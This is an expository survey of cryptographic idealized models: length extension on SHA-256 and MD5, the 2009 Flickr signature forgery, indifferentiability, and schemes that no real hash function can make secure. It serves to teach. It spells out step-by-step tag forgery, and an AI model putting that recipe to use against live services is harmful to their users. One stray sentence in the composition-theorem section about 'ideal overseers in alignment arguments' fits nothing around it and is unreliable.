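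There is also a scheme that is secure in the algebraic model but fails with every real group. It authenticates one message with a secret key that includes two random numbers, γ and δ. The key holder treats the message as a program with a short output, runs it on γ and δ, and publishes the result. The verifier also accepts any message that comes with the element g^γ·h^δ, where nobody knows the logarithm of h. An attacker can submit a program that computes this element, receive it as a plain string, and use it to authenticate a different message. An algebraic attacker would also have to state γ and δ, but the published string is only long enough to hold half of that information.

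Zhandry also questions how much the algebraic model adds in practice. It has an advantage for finite fields, since it covers index calculus. But there are no known algebraic, non-generic attacks on elliptic curves that lack an efficient pairing and fall outside other weak families, such as the anomalous curves. If the attacker's task does not involve outputting a group element, as in breaking public-key encryption, the model imposes no restriction and so coincides with the standard model. In the other known cases, the same schemes are secure in the algebraic model as in the label-free generic model. It is not known whether the algebraic model ever predicts security better.

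## Length extension and the test of indifferentiability

The generic group model gave a false result about ECDSA because it left out a symmetry that every elliptic curve has. The random oracle model similarly leaves out the fact that MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-256 read a message one block at a time. Because of this, an authentication method that is secure with a random oracle fails with all three, and in 2009 two researchers used the weakness to forge requests to the photo-sharing site Flickr. By then cryptographers had a test, indifferentiability, for whether a hash function with this kind of internal structure can stand in for a random oracle.

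### Hashing block by block

Designers of hash functions put most of their effort into a smaller object, a compression function f with inputs of one fixed size. SHA-256's compression function takes a 256-bit chaining value and a 512-bit message block and returns a new 256-bit chaining value. MD5 uses blocks of the same size and a 128-bit chaining value. Both extend f to long messages with a method that Ralph Merkle and Ivan Damgård published in 1989:

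1. Pad the message with a 1 bit, some 0 bits and its own length as a 64-bit number, so that the total is a multiple of 512 bits.
2. Start from a fixed public chaining value, y₀.
3. For each block mᵢ in turn, compute yᵢ = f(yᵢ₋₁, mᵢ).
4. Output the last chaining value as the digest.

With this method, H is collision resistant if f is. If two different messages have the same digest, their last calls to f have the same output. If the inputs to those calls differ, they are a collision in f. If the inputs are the same, the previous chaining values are also the same, and the same argument applies one block earlier. Messages of different lengths have different last blocks, because the last block contains the length, and messages of equal length must differ in some earlier block. The argument therefore always reaches a collision in f.

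*Merkle-Damgård Revisited* (Coron, Dodis and colleagues, 2007) showed that even if the compression function f is perfectly random, the hash function H that Merkle-Damgård builds from it does not behave like a random oracle.

### Forging a tag without the key

Suppose two parties share a secret key K and want to recognise each other's messages. The sender can attach a short tag to each message M, and the receiver can recompute the tag and check that it matches. An obvious choice for the tag is H(K‖M), where ‖ joins two strings.

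This is secure with a random oracle, because the tag on a new message is a fresh random string and an attacker learns nothing about it without submitting an input that starts with K. If K has 128 bits, an attacker who makes 2^60 queries finds K with probability at most 2^-68, and otherwise has to guess the tag.

Chaining breaks the scheme. As a toy example, let the compression function be f(y, m) = y² + 3m + 1 modulo 101, with starting value y₀ = 0 and no padding. If the key is 20, the first chaining value is f(0, 20) = 61, and the tag on the message 9 is f(61, 9) = 12. An attacker who sees this tag can compute f(12, 5) = 59, which is the correct tag on the two-block message 9, 5. The attacker does not need the key, because the tag is the chaining value from which the key holder would have continued.

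Padding makes the real attack only slightly longer. Suppose K is 16 bytes long and M is 30, which makes 46 bytes or 368 bits. SHA-256 fills the 64-byte block with 18 bytes of padding, which depend only on the length of K‖M. To append the 11 bytes ";admin=true", the attacker does the following:

1. It works out the 18 padding bytes.
2. It loads the known tag into the eight 32-bit registers that hold SHA-256's chaining value, in place of y₀.
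3. It runs f on one more block, which contains the 11 new bytes and padding for a total length of 75 bytes, or 600 bits.
4. It sends M, the 18 padding bytes and ";admin=true" as the message, with the result of step 3 as the tag.

The recipient puts K in front of this message, hashes the 75 bytes and gets the same tag. The Cryptopals exercise *Break a SHA-1 keyed MAC using length extension* has programmers carry out the same kind of forgery against SHA-1. An attacker who does not know the length of K can try each plausible length in turn.

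Length extension works with every compression function f because the attacker only needs to call it. Coron and colleagues note that the attack also defeats all 64 previously catalogued ways of building the chain from a block cipher. The random oracle proof does not cover the attack because the attacker resumes H from an intermediate state, and a random oracle has no intermediate states.

### The Flickr forgery

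Thai Duong and Juliano Rizzo used length extension against Flickr in 2009. Flickr let outside programs act on its users' accounts, but required a signature on each request. The signature was the MD5 digest of an 8-byte secret followed by the request's parameters, sorted by name and joined without separators. An attacker with one signed request could therefore append parameters. Because nothing marked where a name ended and its value began, the attacker could also pass off the original text and its padding as the value of one harmless parameter.

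*MD5 hash extension attack breaks API authentication of Flickr* (Rizzo, 2009) reports that an attacker could send valid requests on behalf of any application that used the interface, but needed other vulnerabilities to get into users' accounts. Rizzo listed ten more services whose documentation described the same signing process, though Rizzo and a fellow researcher had not tested them. One of the ten, Remember The Milk, replied that its site was not vulnerable. Vimeo tried to fix the problem by requiring api_key to be the first parameter, but an attacker could put api_key first and still append data. Flickr's owner, Yahoo, acknowledged the flaw nine days after the first notice and announced a fix for the end of September.

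People often cite length extension as a failure of the random oracle model. Koblitz and Menezes have replied that nobody had claimed a security proof for H(K‖M). There is no sign that Flickr relied on one, and Bellare and Rogaway had warned in 1993 that MD5 was too structured to use unmodified. Still, proving H(K‖M) secure in the random oracle model takes only a few lines. A designer could have written that proof, deployed SHA-256, which has no known collisions or preimage attacks, and ended up with an insecure scheme. Because the proof does not reveal the problem, the designer would have had to know about length extension already to avoid it.

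### A cipher inside the compression function

Zhandry gives another example, in which the weakness lies in the compression function itself. A block cipher E scrambles a fixed-length string under a key, and anyone with the key can reverse the scrambling. The Davies–Meyer method turns a block cipher into a compression function by setting f(x, y) = E_y(x) ⊕ x, with the message block y as the key. The symbol ⊕ means adding two strings bit by bit without carrying, so any string added to itself gives zero. SHA-256 has this form, except that it adds 32-bit words instead of single bits.

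The scheme encrypts a message m under a key k by picking a random r and sending r together with O(k, r) ⊕ m, where O is the random oracle. Black, Rogaway and Shrimpton (2003) pointed out in *Encryption-Scheme Security in the Presence of Key-Dependent Messages* that ordinary definitions of secure encryption do not guarantee security if the message depends on the key. A backup program that encrypts a disk holding its own key might run into this problem. They defined a stronger goal that covers such messages and showed that a scheme can easily meet it in the random oracle model. The scheme above meets it because O(k, r) is a fresh random string to anyone who has not queried the oracle on k, and XORing a message with such a string hides the message even if it is k itself.

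If a designer replaces O with a Davies–Meyer function, the mask becomes E_r(k) ⊕ k. Encrypting the key under itself then gives E_r(k) ⊕ k ⊕ k, which equals E_r(k). The ciphertext also contains r, so anyone who sees it can decrypt E_r(k) and recover k. Zhandry credits the break to *Security under Key-Dependent Inputs* by Halevi and Krawczyk (2007), who became interested in the question because of existing storage encryption systems.

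The break works even if E is an ideal cipher, which applies an independent random permutation for each key. Coron and colleagues note more generally that anyone who has y and f(x, y) ⊕ x can compute x, which would be infeasible if f were a random function. Running the cipher backwards from zero also gives an x for which f(x, y) = x. Finding such an x for a random function with 256-bit outputs would take about 2^256 attempts.

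Zhandry puts length extension and this case in one class, in which a particular scheme fails with a particular hash function. Each example involves a feature of the hash function that designers can avoid, whereas no choice of hash function makes the schemes of Canetti and colleagues secure. But avoiding known features does not protect against unknown ones, so designers needed a general condition.

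### A simulator for the smaller part

Maurer, Renner and Holenstein introduced the condition in *Indifferentiability, Impossibility Results on Reductions, and Applications to the Random Oracle Methodology* (2003). Maurer and Renner recall in *From Indifferentiability to Constructive Cryptography (and Back)* (2016) that the purpose was to explain the result of Canetti and colleagues more simply. Coron and colleagues made indifferentiability a design goal for hash functions in 2005.

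The definition describes a program, the distinguisher, that can send queries to two boxes. One box hashes messages of any length, and the other answers queries to the compression function. The distinguisher has to work out which of two arrangements it faces:

- In the real arrangement, the second box is an ideal f and the first box runs the actual construction, such as chaining, with that f.
- In the ideal arrangement, the first box is a random oracle H and the second is a simulator, an efficient program that can query H and has to invent answers that pass for those of f.

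The simulator does not see the distinguisher's queries to H. The construction is indifferentiable from a random oracle if there is a simulator such that, for every distinguisher with a limited number of queries, its probabilities of outputting 1 in the two arrangements differ by less than some negligible ε.

The definition includes the second box because a real compression function is public, so attackers can compute it themselves. Without that box, plain chaining would pass the test, since its digests look random to anyone who cannot call f.

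Maurer and colleagues proved in their composition theorem that a construction indifferentiable from a random oracle can replace the oracle in a scheme without loss of security, provided that f is ideal. Nobody has proved a comparable theorem for the ideal overseers in alignment arguments.

The proof starts with any attacker on the scheme that uses the construction. Replacing the construction with H, and f with the simulator, changes the attacker's chance of winning by less than ε, because otherwise the scheme and the attacker together would make a successful distinguisher. The attacker and the simulator combined are an attacker on the scheme with a random oracle, so the existing proof limits their chance of winning. The original attacker's chance is at most that limit plus ε.

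The simulator resembles the reduction in the Full Domain Hash proof, which observes the forger's queries and chooses the answers. Many random oracle proofs depend on both abilities, so Coron and colleagues wanted the definition to preserve them. Outputs that only look random would not be enough.

### Why plain chaining fails and how to repair it

A distinguisher needs only three queries to recognise plain chaining. It queries the first box on a one-block message m₁ to get the digest u, then the second box for f(u, m₂), and then the first box on the two-block message m₁‖m₂. In the real arrangement, the last two answers are always equal. In the ideal arrangement, the simulator receives u and m₂ but cannot find out m₁, so it cannot query H on m₁‖m₂. It has to guess the digest, and with 256-bit digests it is right with probability 2^-256. This test uses length extension, and padding does not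 change the outcome.

Coron and colleagues proved that four small changes are enough to pass:

- Encode messages so that no encoded message is the beginning of another. One way is to put the length in the first block, but then a program has to know the length before it starts. Another is to use one bit of every block to mark whether it is the last.
- Drop some bits of the final chaining value. SHA-384 and SHA-224 already do this, since they shorten the outputs of SHA-512 and SHA-256.
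- Apply a second, independent function g to the final chaining value.
- Put a block of zeros in front of the message, hash it, and hash the result again. This needs only two calls to an existing function such as SHA-1.

A simulator can succeed under the encoding with marked blocks. The digest of the one-block message m₁ is u = f(y₀, 1‖m₁), while the computation for m₁‖m₂ starts with f(y₀, 0‖m₁), an unrelated value. Extending u does not give the digest of any message, so the simulator can answer f(u, m₂) at random. If the distinguisher computes the digest of m₁‖m₂ properly, the simulator first receives y₀ and 0‖m₁ and returns a random w. It then receives w and 1‖m₂, finds w in its records, recovers m₁, queries H for the digest of m₁‖m₂, and returns that digest.

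The simulation fails if two chaining values are equal or if the distinguisher guesses one it has not computed. Coron and colleagues bound the advantage of a distinguisher that makes q queries on messages of up to ℓ blocks by a constant times ℓ²q²/2^n, where n is the length of the chaining value. With n = 256, messages of up to 2^10 blocks and 2^80 queries, the bound is 2^-76 times the constant.

If the designer instead drops s bits of the output, 2^s replaces 2^n in the bound. SHA-224 drops only 32 bits, so the bound guarantees nothing beyond about 2^16 queries, and an attacker can extend a digest by trying all 2^32 possible values of the missing bits. Coron and colleagues suggest dropping 256 bits from SHA-512, and say that the outputs of MD5 and SHA-1 are too short for this repair.

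Hashing a digest again does not always help. Coron and colleagues consider the construction f(h(x)), where f is a random oracle and h is an ordinary collision-resistant hash function. The distinguisher can compute h(m) itself and send only the result to the second box, so the simulator has to produce H(m) without access to m, and fails. The repair with g has a similar form, but the distinguisher needs the second box to compute the chaining value, so the simulator can recover the message from its records.

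All four repairs also work if f is the Davies–Meyer function built from an ideal cipher, although that function on its own is not indifferentiable from a random function. The simulator then has to answer both encryption and decryption queries to the cipher.

Unmodified SHA-256 can still replace a random oracle in some schemes. The result on encodings implies that it can when all inputs have the same length. In *Salvaging Merkle-Damgård for Practical Applications*, Dodis, Ristenpart and Shrimpton (2009) looked for weaker conditions that plain chaining does meet. In a scheme such as Full Domain Hash, the attacker knows every message that the signer hashes, so the simulator can be allowed to see those queries too. The simulator then learns m₁ in the three-query test and can answer correctly. Dodis and colleagues proved that plain chaining passes this weaker version of the test.

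### Sponges

SHA-3 uses a different design, the sponge, which keeps much of its internal state out of the digest. The state has 1,600 bits, which SHA3-256 divides into a rate of 1,088 bits and a capacity of 512. The function XORs each message block into the rate, then scrambles the whole state with a fixed permutation. After the last block, it outputs bits only from the rate. The 256-bit digest leaves 1,344 bits of the state unknown, so nobody can use it to resume the computation.

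The sponge's designers proved in 2008 that if the permutation is random, a distinguisher must make about 2^(c/2) calls to it to tell a sponge from a random oracle, where c is the length of the capacity in bits. The exponent is c/2 because of the birthday bound, which also limits collision resistance. Among 2^(c/2) states, two are likely to agree in all c bits of the capacity. An attacker who finds such a pair can choose the next blocks to make the rates agree as well, which produces a collision.

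For SHA3-256 the bound is about 2^256 calls. Brute force finds a collision in a 256-bit digest after only about 2^128 attempts, so the sponge structure adds no practical weakness.

### A server that deletes the file

*Careful with Composition* (Ristenpart, Shacham and Shrimpton, 2011) describes a scheme that the composition theorem does not cover. For several years, cryptographers had assumed that the theorem covered every scheme. In the scheme, a client stores a file M with a server and later checks that the server still has it. The client sends a random challenge C, the server replies with H(M‖C), and the client compares the reply with the hash it computes itself.

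With a random oracle, a server that deleted the file almost certainly cannot answer the challenge. Suppose the file has p bits, the challenge s bits and the response r bits, and the server kept n bits of notes. Ristenpart and colleagues proved that if the server makes q oracle queries, it passes with probability at most q/2^(p−n) + q/2^s + 1/2^r. The three terms bound, in order, its chances of reconstructing the file from the notes, anticipating the challenge and guessing the response. For a one-megabyte file with 64 bytes of notes, a 128-bit challenge, a 256-bit response and 2^60 queries, the bound is about 2^-68.

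Now let H be SHA-512 with half of its output dropped, one of the constructions that Coron and colleagues proved indifferentiable. The server hashes the file up to the end of its last full block, saves the 512-bit chaining value and deletes the file. When the challenge arrives, it continues hashing from the saved value and sends the correct reply. It has stored only 64 bytes, though the file may be several gigabytes long. A server could do the same with SHA3-256 by keeping the 200-byte state.

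The indifferentiability proof and the composition theorem are both correct, but the theorem's proof merges the attacker with the simulator, which assumes a single attacker that remembers everything. The audit has two stages, with limited memory between them. In the first stage, the server has M and writes its notes, and in the second it has only the notes and C.

When the server computes the chaining value Y in the first stage, the simulator records that Y came from M. In the second stage, the server queries f(Y, C). To answer consistently, the simulator must look up Y to find M, then query the random oracle for the digest of M‖C. But its first-stage records are unavailable in the second stage, because they contain the whole file and the server cannot pass them on in its notes. Ristenpart and colleagues therefore restate the theorem for single-stage games, in which one attacker keeps all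 its memory throughout. Signature unforgeability and the usual definitions of encryption security are single-stage games.

If the server has to reply with H(C‖M) instead, it must process the file after it learns the challenge, so the shortcut no longer works. SafeStore, the storage system that inspired the example, uses this order, and Ristenpart and colleagues do not think anyone deployed the insecure one. But a designer who relied on the random oracle proof would consider the two orders equally good, and the usual reading of the composition theorem would seem to confirm this for an actual hash function.

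Several other definitions of security have more than one stage, including those for password-based encryption and for deterministic encryption, which uses no randomness. Ristenpart and colleagues show that indifferentiability cannot guarantee security under these definitions. They add to the ideal f a public notepad where anyone can store a string and read it later. The construction stays indifferentiable because the simulator can provide a notepad too. But in a two-stage game, the first attacker can write down the secret messages for the second to read. No real compression function has a notepad, so this does not break any deployed scheme. It does rule out a general proof that indifferentiability alone implies security under these definitions.

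One of these multi-stage definitions formalises resistance to length extension, and Ristenpart and colleagues knew of no other that does. They expected indifferentiable hash functions to satisfy this definition but had no proof.

They also proposed a stronger condition, reset indifferentiability, in which the distinguisher may erase the simulator's memory at any time. Under this condition, the composition theorem holds for games with any number of stages. But they proved that a large class of hash functions that read the message once cannot meet it. Luykx, Andreeva and colleagues extended this result to every method of building a random oracle for long inputs from one for short inputs in *Impossibility Results for Indifferentiability with Resets* (2012).

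Other work has recovered part of the theorem. Ristenpart and colleagues analysed several deterministic and related encryption schemes directly and proved them secure with a class of indifferentiable hash functions. Mittelbach's *Salvaging Indifferentiability in a Multi-stage Setting* showed that the composition theorem still holds for a multi-stage game if the attacker cannot usefully start a hash computation in one stage and finish it in another. The storage audit does not meet this condition, but the main definition for deterministic encryption does with several common constructions.

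### The part that stays ideal

Even for single-stage games, the theorem assumes an ideal compression function, cipher or permutation. This assumption is false for SHA-256's compression function, just as the random oracle assumption is false for SHA-256. But the proof covers how the hash function joins blocks together, so cryptanalysts can concentrate on a function with fixed-size inputs. They already do this, since the published collision attacks on versions of SHA-256 with fewer rounds work inside the compression function.

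The result also depends on which part the theorist idealizes. The encryption scheme that uses O(k, r) is secure if f is a random function, but it can be broken if f is a Davies–Meyer function and the theorist idealizes the cipher inside it.

Maurer and colleagues showed that a designer cannot avoid this by starting from an object that really exists, such as a long public random string used to select a hash function from a large family. They proved that no construction from a finite random string is indifferentiable from a random oracle, because the string contains a fixed amount of randomness while the oracle supplies fresh randomness for every new input. Their theorem implies the earlier result of Canetti and colleagues.

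## Schemes that no real hash function can make secure

Cryptographers call a scheme uninstantiable if it is secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function. Canetti and colleagues constructed such schemes in 1998, starting from a simple trick with a single function.

### One function, then a family

Suppose a party holds a secret. When it receives a message m, it queries the oracle on m and reveals the secret if the answer is f(m), where f is a fixed hash function. With a random oracle and 256-bit answers, each message reveals the secret with probability 2^-256, so someone who sends 2^60 messages learns it with probability at most 2^-196. If the designer replaces the oracle with f, every message reveals the secret.

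This scheme mentions f, which violates Bellare and Rogaway's condition that a scheme must not refer to the function that will replace the oracle. Designers can also avoid this problem by choosing the hash function at random after the scheme is fixed, so that the scheme cannot mention the chosen function. Canetti and colleagues therefore considered families of functions f_s, one for each seed s of k bits. A setup phase draws s and publishes it, and everyone, including the attacker, uses f_s.

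### A function and its own description

Requiring f_s to look random to someone who holds s would be too strict, since that person can compute every output. Canetti and colleagues looked for a weaker requirement that a good replacement for a random oracle should meet.

A relation is a set of pairs (x, y). It is evasive if no efficient program that queries a random oracle O can find an x for which (x, O(x)) is in the set, except with negligible probability. For example, the pairs in which y is all zeros form an evasive relation, but the pairs in which y starts with a zero do not, because O(x) starts with a zero for about half of all inputs. A family of functions f_s is correlation intractable if, for every evasive relation, an efficient program given a random seed s has only a negligible chance of finding an x for which (x, f_s(x)) is in the relation.

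Collision resistance is a requirement of the same kind, where the relation is that two different inputs have the same output. The Fiat–Shamir transform needs a similar property, because a cheating prover succeeds by finding a first message that hashes to a challenge it can answer.

No family is correlation intractable. For any family, the relation made up of the pairs (s, f_s(s)) for every seed s is a counterexample. Each x is the first element of at most one pair, so a random oracle's answer on x completes a pair with probability at most 2^-256, and the relation is evasive. But anyone who receives s can output s itself, and (s, f_s(s)) is always in the relation. In a toy family with f_s(x) = x² + s·x + 1 modulo 101, the relation contains (7, 99) and (8, 28). A random oracle with the same range returns 99 on input 7 with probability 1/101, while the function with seed 7 always does.

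The argument needs inputs long enough to hold the seed, but restricting inputs to shorter lengths does not by itself prevent the attack. Suppose seeds are 300 bits long, and inputs and outputs are 256 bits each. An attacker can submit the first 256 bits of the seed as x. The other 44 bits can take 2^44 values, so at most 2^44 of the 2^256 possible outputs can come from a seed that starts with x. The hash function always returns one of these outputs, but a random oracle does so with probability at most 2^-212. Canetti and colleagues proved that correlation intractability remains impossible whenever the seed is noticeably shorter than the input and output together. They left open whether functions with longer seeds could achieve it.

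### A signature scheme that reveals its key

Canetti and colleagues turned the relation into an attack by modifying a secure signature scheme. Before signing a message m, the signer queries the oracle on m. If (m, O(m)) is in the relation, the signer outputs the secret key, and otherwise it signs as usual. The verifier accepts anything as a signature on such a message. With a random oracle, nobody can find such a message, so the altered scheme is as secure as the original. When a function f_s from the family replaces the oracle, an attacker can get the key by asking for a signature on s.

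So far this shows only that every family fails with some scheme, and a scheme written to defeat one family might still be secure with another. The second version removes this possibility by letting the message specify the function. The signer reads the message as a program, runs it on the message, and compares the result with the oracle's output on the same message. If the oracle is random, the outputs match with probability 2^-256, whatever the program is. An attacker facing a real hash function can submit that function's own program, including the seed, and the outputs always match. The scheme is defined without reference to any particular hash function, so it satisfies Bellare and Rogaway's condition.

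The remaining difficulty is the signer's running time. Every efficient hash function runs in polynomial time, but no single polynomial bounds them all. The signer therefore has to allow slightly more than polynomial time, such as n^(log n) steps for an n-bit input, which is 2^100 steps when n is 1,024. A fixed limit of a million steps would be enough to break the scheme with SHA-256, but the theorem covers every efficient hash function.

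Canetti and colleagues solved this with short proofs of computation, which the cryptographer Silvio Micali had constructed in the random oracle model. Such a proof shows that a program gives a certain result within t steps. The time needed to check it grows only with a power of log t, which is 100 when t is 2^100. The time needed to produce it depends on how long the program actually runs, not on t. In the final scheme, the signer does the following:

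1. It reads the message as a program p followed by a proof π.
2. It queries the oracle on p and receives y.
3. It checks whether π proves that p, when run on its own text, outputs y within t steps.
4. If the proof is valid, it outputs the secret key. Otherwise it signs the message as usual.

The attacker has to run the hash function and prove the result, which is feasible because the hash function is efficient. Micali's proofs also use a random oracle, and replacing it with a real hash function might let someone prove false claims. The attack still works, because the attacker's claim is true and every true claim has a valid proof whichever function replaces the oracle.

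The theorem about signatures requires no hardness assumption, because a random oracle is enough to build a secure signature scheme. Canetti and colleagues altered public-key encryption in the same way, assuming that a secure scheme exists in the random oracle model. The altered scheme leaves a message unencrypted if it contains a valid proof, and its decryption procedure outputs the secret key when given a ciphertext that contains one. They claimed that the technique works for practically any cryptographic task. Adding a check for such a proof to a scheme that is secure in the random oracle model produces another that is equally secure in the model but has no secure implementation.

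The theorem shows that a scheme with a random oracle proof can still have a structural flaw. Many cryptographers had believed that such a proof rules out these flaws, so that any attack must exploit a defect in the chosen hash function. But Canetti and colleagues called their schemes unnatural and did not claim that any published scheme had the same problem. They also disagreed with one another about what the theorem means for practice. An engineer would reject a signer that runs code from a message and then releases its key, even without knowing the theorem.

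The original attack needs a message long enough to hold a program and a proof, but Canetti and colleagues later extended the result to signature schemes that accept only short messages. *Random-Oracle Uninstantiability from Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, by Brzuska, Farshim and Mittelbach, reports that Matthew Green and colleagues found uninstantiable schemes that encrypt a single bit at a time.

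### A second way to convince the verifier

The Fiat–Shamir transform is a less artificial target because engineers use it widely. The attack on it grew out of research on zero-knowledge proofs, whose simulators must work even when the verifier breaks the rules. Almost all simulators had used the verifier's program as a black box. *How to Go Beyond the Black-Box Simulation Barrier* (Barak, 2008), the full version of work from 2001, presented the first simulators that use the program's code.

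In Barak's protocol, the prover can convince the verifier by showing either that its claim is true or that it committed beforehand to a program that predicts the verifier's next message. An honest verifier chooses that message at random, so a cheating prover cannot do the second. A simulator can, because it has the verifier's program and can commit to it.

The Fiat–Shamir transform replaces the verifier with a hash function whose program is public. In Barak's protocol, a cheating prover can commit to this program, which predicts the challenge exactly, and then convince readers of a false claim. A random oracle has no program to commit to. *On the (In)security of Fischlin's Paradigm* describes the attack on Barak's protocol as the starting point for Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Kalai's 2003 counterexample. Barak's protocol takes more than three messages, so Goldwasser and Kalai needed further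 tools to build a three-message identification scheme. With any real hash function, the transform turns their scheme into a signature scheme in which an attacker can forge signatures on any message.

Here the identification scheme is contrived, but the transform is standard. The result means no hash function makes the Fiat–Shamir transform safe for every secure identification scheme. It does not show that Schnorr signatures are insecure, since there is no second way to pass Schnorr's verifier.

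Goldwasser and Kalai's protocol is also only computationally sound, so a prover with unlimited computing power could cheat even in the interactive version. Some cryptographers conjectured that a suitable hash function exists for proofs that are sound against unlimited provers. Zhandry notes that later work showed the usual methods cannot prove this conjecture from standard assumptions.

In 2005, Marc Fischlin had proposed another way of removing the verifier, in which the hash function has less influence on the conversation. The prover runs several copies of an interactive proof. In each copy it tries one challenge after another until the hash of the conversation ends in a fixed number of zeros, and it publishes the conversations that pass. If the claim is false, the prover can answer only one challenge per copy. With 13 copies and 10 zeros in each, an attempt therefore succeeds with probability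 2^-130. The prover does not compute the challenge by hashing its commitment, so Goldwasser and Kalai's counterexample does not seem to apply.

Ananth and colleagues found a different counterexample. They added a second mode to the underlying proof, in which the prover names a hash function. The verifier uses that function to compute the only challenge it will accept, which is the first one that passes the test for zeros. This is safe when the proof is interactive, because the verifier picks its challenge at random and rarely picks that one. Once a real hash function replaces the oracle, a cheating prover can name that function, and passing the first check then guarantees passing the second. The counterexample works for every hash function that runs within a time bound fixed in advance, and a generous bound includes SHA-1 and other common functions. A hash function that takes longer than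 that to compute might still be secure.

### An obfuscated program in the ciphertext

Ordinary public-key encryption uses fresh random bits, often called coins, so encrypting the same message twice gives different ciphertexts. Databases sometimes need equal messages to have equal ciphertexts, for example to search encrypted records. Encrypt-with-Hash, which Mihir Bellare, Alexandra Boldyreva and Adam O'Neill proposed in 2007, computes the coins by hashing the public key and the message. They proved in the random oracle model that the scheme is secure for messages that are hard to guess, provided the underlying encryption method is secure.

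For a fixed hash function H, a simple counterexample is an encryption method that sends the message in the clear whenever its coins equal the hash of the public key and message. Random coins practically never equal this hash, so the method is secure on its own, but Encrypt-with-Hash always uses the hash as the coins and so reveals every message. Adding a random seed to the hash and publishing it with the public key prevents this attack, because the encryption method receives the coins but not the seed.

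The seed also prevents Canetti and colleagues' trick from being used directly. Under the security definition, messages cannot depend on the public key, so a message cannot contain the program of the seeded hash function. Only the attacker who later sees the public key and the ciphertext has the seed. Brzuska and colleagues got around this by putting the trigger in the ciphertext as an obfuscated program.

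They used indistinguishability obfuscation. It guarantees only that if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart. Their construction also needs a pseudorandom generator G, which stretches a short random string into a longer one that looks random. Suppose G turns 256 bits into 512. Given a public key pk, a message m and coins r and r′, the altered encryption method works as follows:

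1. It computes t = G(r).
2. It encrypts m with the original method, using t as the coins, to get c.
3. It writes a program P that contains pk, m and t. P takes another program h as its input, runs h on pk and m, and applies G to the first 256 bits of the result. If this gives t, P outputs m, and otherwise it outputs 0.
4. It obfuscates P, using r′ as the coins for the obfuscator, and sends the obfuscated program along with c.

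The recipient decrypts c and ignores the program. If the hash function supplies the coins, the attacker reads the seed from the public key and gives P the program of the seeded hash function as h. This program produces the same r that the encryption used, so P always outputs m.

The altered method is still secure when its coins are random. Nobody can efficiently distinguish t from a random 512-bit string, so the proof replaces t with such a string. G has at most 2^256 different outputs, so the random string is one of them with probability at most 2^-256. Otherwise, P outputs 0 on every input, and its obfuscation is indistinguishable from that of a program that always outputs 0 and contains nothing about m.

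This argument needs the generator. Without it, P would compare the output of h with r directly. For every r there is a program that simply outputs r, so P would differ from the zero program on some input, and the obfuscator's guarantee would not apply.

The range of hash functions the theorem covers depends on the obfuscator. With an obfuscator for circuits, which accept inputs of a fixed size, the theorem covers every hash function up to a chosen description length, which can be set to include any finite list of standard functions. With an obfuscator for Turing machines, which accept inputs of any length, it covers all hash functions. In 2015, both kinds of obfuscator rested on new and uncertain assumptions. Zhandry later reached the same conclusion from a variant of learning with errors, the problem of solving linear equations that contain small random errors.

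Brzuska and colleagues extended the attack to the Fujisaki–Okamoto transform, a widely used method that strengthens encryption against attackers who can request decryptions. They also applied it to one method for encrypting messages that depend on the key and to another for removing duplicate files from encrypted storage. They say their results apply to natural transformations but not to natural schemes. The attack needs an encryption method that attaches a program revealing the message, and nobody knew whether Encrypt-with-Hash fails with an ordinary method such as ElGamal.

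One suggested way to exclude such methods is to require that ciphertexts look like random strings. Current obfuscated programs have visible structure, so a ciphertext containing one would not look random. An obfuscator that could make a program that always outputs zero look random would defeat this defence.

### Five kinds of failure

Zhandry sorts the known failures of the random oracle model into five types. Some are defects in a hash function or a definition. Zhandry regards the uninstantiable schemes, which no real hash function can make secure, as the most troubling.

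| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Zhandry's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One scheme fails with one hash function | The tag H(K‖M) with SHA-256 | Avoid the design feature, usually by choosing an indifferentiable hash function |
| 2 | For each hash function, some scheme written for it fails | Encrypt-with-Hash, with an encryption method that compares its coins with H | The model should let the encryption method query the oracle, and then no security proof exists |
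| 3 | One scheme fails with every hash function | The signature scheme of Canetti and colleagues | The main reason for doubt about random oracle proofs |
| 4 | The definition lets a simulator program the oracle | Single-message zero-knowledge proofs without a shared random string | Let simulators see queries but not choose answers |
| 5 | No standard-model proof of a certain kind exists | Full Domain Hash | No attack follows, and the scheme may be secure |

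The second type is partly a fault in how cryptographers state their theorems. The original proof for Encrypt-with-Hash assumes that the encryption method never uses the oracle, but there are only a few standard hash functions, so in practice two parts of a system may well use the same one.

### Code as an input

All known uninstantiable schemes rely on the fact that a real hash function has code, which an attacker can give to another tool, such as a proof system or an obfuscator, to break the scheme. A random oracle has no code, so this attack is impossible in the model. The attack works with any program that computes the hash function, so a stronger hash function offers no protection.

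Zhandry's augmented random oracle model tries to account for this. It adds a second oracle, M, which represents any efficient tool that runs programs. These programs can query the random oracle, so the random oracle behaves as if it had code. The attacker and the building blocks of a scheme may use M, but the method that combines the blocks may not. M can act as the obfuscator from the attack by Brzuska and colleagues, and Encrypt-with-Hash fails in this model as it does with real hash functions. The Fiat–Shamir transform also fails for computationally sound protocols, as Goldwasser and Kalai's result suggests.

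Other cases have proofs in the new model. The Fiat–Shamir transform is sound for proofs that hold against unlimited provers, provided its hash input includes a long enough public random string. Encrypt-with-Hash is secure if the encryption method is lossy, which means one can secretly replace the public key with another whose ciphertexts contain almost no information about the message. The attack by Brzuska and colleagues cannot use a lossy method, because the attached program determines m.

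These proofs cover the known techniques for building uninstantiable schemes but might not cover a new one. The model also adds nothing when a designer builds a scheme directly instead of from arbitrary building blocks. If the attacker keeps all its memory, as in the usual games, it can imitate M by itself, and the model gives the same results as the ordinary one.

Cryptographers have also built special hash functions that provably meet the needs of particular schemes. These are usually slow, but some people treat them as evidence that a fast function such as SHA-256 would work too. That inference assumes that a well-designed hash function has every security property that any hash function can have. Zhandry shows that this is false if a strong form of obfuscation exists, because there are two properties that hash functions can have separately but no real hash function can have together. The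 first is that no seed makes the function lose too much information about its input. The second is that the function stays hard to invert even given side information about the input, as long as the input is infeasible to compute from that information alone. A random oracle has both properties in the ordinary model.

In 2022, Zhandry noted that natural examples of schemes that no real hash function can make secure had never led to a real-world attack. Three years later, cryptographers used a hash function's own code to attack a standard type of Fiat–Shamir proof.

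## The 2025 attack on Fiat–Shamir proofs of computation

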